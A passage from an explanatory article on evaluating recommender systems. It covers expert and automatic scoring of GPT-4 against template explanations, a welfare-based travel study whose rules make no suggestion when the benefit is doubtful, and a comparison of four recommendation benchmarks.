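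Much of the gap comes from the choice of scoring categories. Leaving out explanations and conversation, where a system with fixed templates can hardly compete, lowers GPT-4's overall score to about 3.70 and raises the other system's to about 3.41. GPT-4's lead shrinks from 0.83 to 0.29, and it still leads mainly because it was better at working out what the user wanted. Whether a measure of utility should include pleasant conversation depends on the user's purpose, and someone looking for a restaurant for tonight probably cares more about the restaurant than the conversation.

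The experts also rated the less reliable explanations as more faithful to the facts, much as the participants in the financial advice experiment preferred the pleasanter adviser. They gave GPT-4's explanations 4.02 for faithfulness and the templates 3.78, but an automatic check against the catalogue gave GPT-4 81.7% and the templates 97.1%. Mehta reports the missing 18.3% as factual errors, although the formula would also count claims that the catalogue couldn't settle.

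GPT-4 recommended only 12.4% of the catalogue, compared with 31.5% for collaborative filtering, and concentrated on items with a large presence online. Other automatic measures revealed this fault, which a single user would never notice.

Mehta identifies the main weakness, which is that experts may not share users' perceptions. A film scholar may score a slow Hungarian drama highly for a viewer who will turn it off after ten minutes. A statistical weakness is that the good agreement the paper reports between experts must come from a fairly small number of scenarios that two or more of them saw. Each expert scored 70 to 80 scenarios, which makes at most 960 assessments of 847 scenarios.

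### When a recommender should stay silent

A travel study from August 2026 starts from welfare instead of scoring finished recommendations. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, consider apps that suggest where to go after work. A bad restaurant across town costs the user an hour in traffic that nobody can refund. They define the worth of an outing as

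net utility = benefit of the activity − cost of the trip + a random element

A venue's net utility is its benefit to a person minus the money and travel time it takes, weighted by how much that person minds each. A popular venue can match someone's tastes and still have negative net utility.

They then derive two rules for what a recommender may suggest. Under the first, an activity qualifies only if the probability that its net utility is at least zero exceeds a threshold. Under the second, it qualifies only if its expected regret, the utility the user gives up by not doing the best alternative, stays below a limit. The recommender picks from the qualifying activities by its usual ranking. If none qualifies, it makes no suggestion and the user chooses alone.

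An invented case shows how the rules work. A concert has an estimated benefit of 0.9 and a travel cost of 0.7, so its net utility is 0.2. A nearby café has a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1, a net utility of 0.4. The usual ranking prefers the concert. In Uğurel and Yabe's model, the uncertainty of an estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the number of trips on which the user has given feedback, down to a minimum of 0.15. With a threshold of 70%, the first rule gives:

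| Trips with feedback | Chance the concert is worthwhile | Chance the café is worthwhile | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 66% | None |
| 4 | 66% | 79% | Café |
| 16 | 79% | 95% | Concert |

With little information the system suggests nothing, and with more it suggests the safer option. With plenty of information both activities qualify, and the usual ranking selects the concert again, although the café is worth twice as much. The first rule screens out harmful outings but not inferior ones. The second rule would reject the concert at any regret limit below 0.2.

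Stricter rules aren't always better. If *p* is the share of occasions on which something qualifies, then:

average utility = *p* × utility of the suggestions made + (1 − *p*) × utility of people's own choices

Suppose people's own choices are worth 0.05, and they fall back on those choices whenever a rule blocks a suggestion. A rule that lets through half the suggestions, worth 0.4 on average, gives an average value of 0.225, while a stricter rule that lets through a quarter, worth 0.5 on average, gives only 0.163. Uğurel and Yabe prove that there is a single best level of strictness if ordinary recommendations beat people's own choices on average and the errors follow a bell curve.

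They tested the rules on 250 simulated travellers in a grid-shaped city over 60 days, with five repetitions. Some travellers weighed every option, some took the first acceptable one, and some did whatever they had done the day before. The last column of the table compares travellers who followed a suggestion with the same travellers in a run without a recommender.

| Policy | Mean net utility | Trips worth less than nothing | No suggestion made | Followers left worse off |
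|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | 100% | – |
| Usual ranking | 0.089 | 36.7% | 33% | 39.7% |
| First rule, threshold 60% | 0.231 | 24.8% | 62% | 32.2% |
| Second rule | 0.242 | 22.8% | 45% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of tastes | 0.377 | 17.6% | 41% | 27.8% |

The usual ranking helped 43.8% of its followers and harmed 39.7%, a split that can't be seen in the average of 0.089. The second rule closed 53% of the gap between the usual ranking and perfect knowledge (the paper puts it at roughly two-thirds). Even the recommender with perfect knowledge of tastes left more than a quarter of its followers worse off, because it ignored traffic and what each traveller would have done alone. The first rule had two best thresholds, 30% and 60%, although the proof predicts only one. The difference between them is small enough to be chance.

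As with other simulated users, the designers set the utility that the rules then improve. The simulated travellers all drive, and nobody has compared them with real travellers. Uğurel and Yabe varied their assumptions in 35 ways and the policies kept the same order in 34, so the result doesn't depend on one particular set of assumptions. However, the recommender has to learn how satisfied travellers were after each trip, which a real app would have to find out through surveys. The regret calculation also considers only alternatives already on the recommender's list, so an excellent park missing from that list adds no measured regret.

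### Four yardsticks compared

| Test | Source of the yardstick | Independence from clicks and purchases | Failure it can detect | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecoAtlas, by Aouali and colleagues | Products that one person bought or rated highly within a week | Low, though the ratings add some hindsight | A plausible set that doesn't match what people buy | Regret, overspending, better products left unbought |
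| τ-Rec, by Narasimhan and Narasimhan | Requirements that the researchers wrote and a program checks | High | Ignoring a requirement, failing to ask, succeeding only sometimes | A film that meets every requirement and bores the user |
| HELM, by Mehta | Experts' scores for five qualities, plus automatic checks | High | Misread aims, poor explanations, a narrow choice of items | Differences between experts' and users' tastes |
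| Travel study, by Uğurel and Yabe | Benefit minus travel cost, set in a simulation | High in the simulation | Suggestions that are worse than none | Anything that the formula leaves out |

None of the four tests includes recipients' own judgments of whether a recommendation helped them. RecoAtlas uses only real customers' records. The users in τ-Rec and the travel study are software, and HELM's experts judge on behalf of scripted users.

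The tests also differ in how they treat a system that recommends nothing or admits its limits. RecoAtlas fixes the number of products a model must return, so a model can't gain by telling a shopper that she already has everything she needs. In five of its sixty tasks, τ-Rec rewards a model for honestly saying that nothing fits, and HELM has experts score whether a system admits its limits. In the travel study, the best-performing rule made no suggestion on 45% of occasions, each of which a company that counted clicks would record as a lost opportunity.
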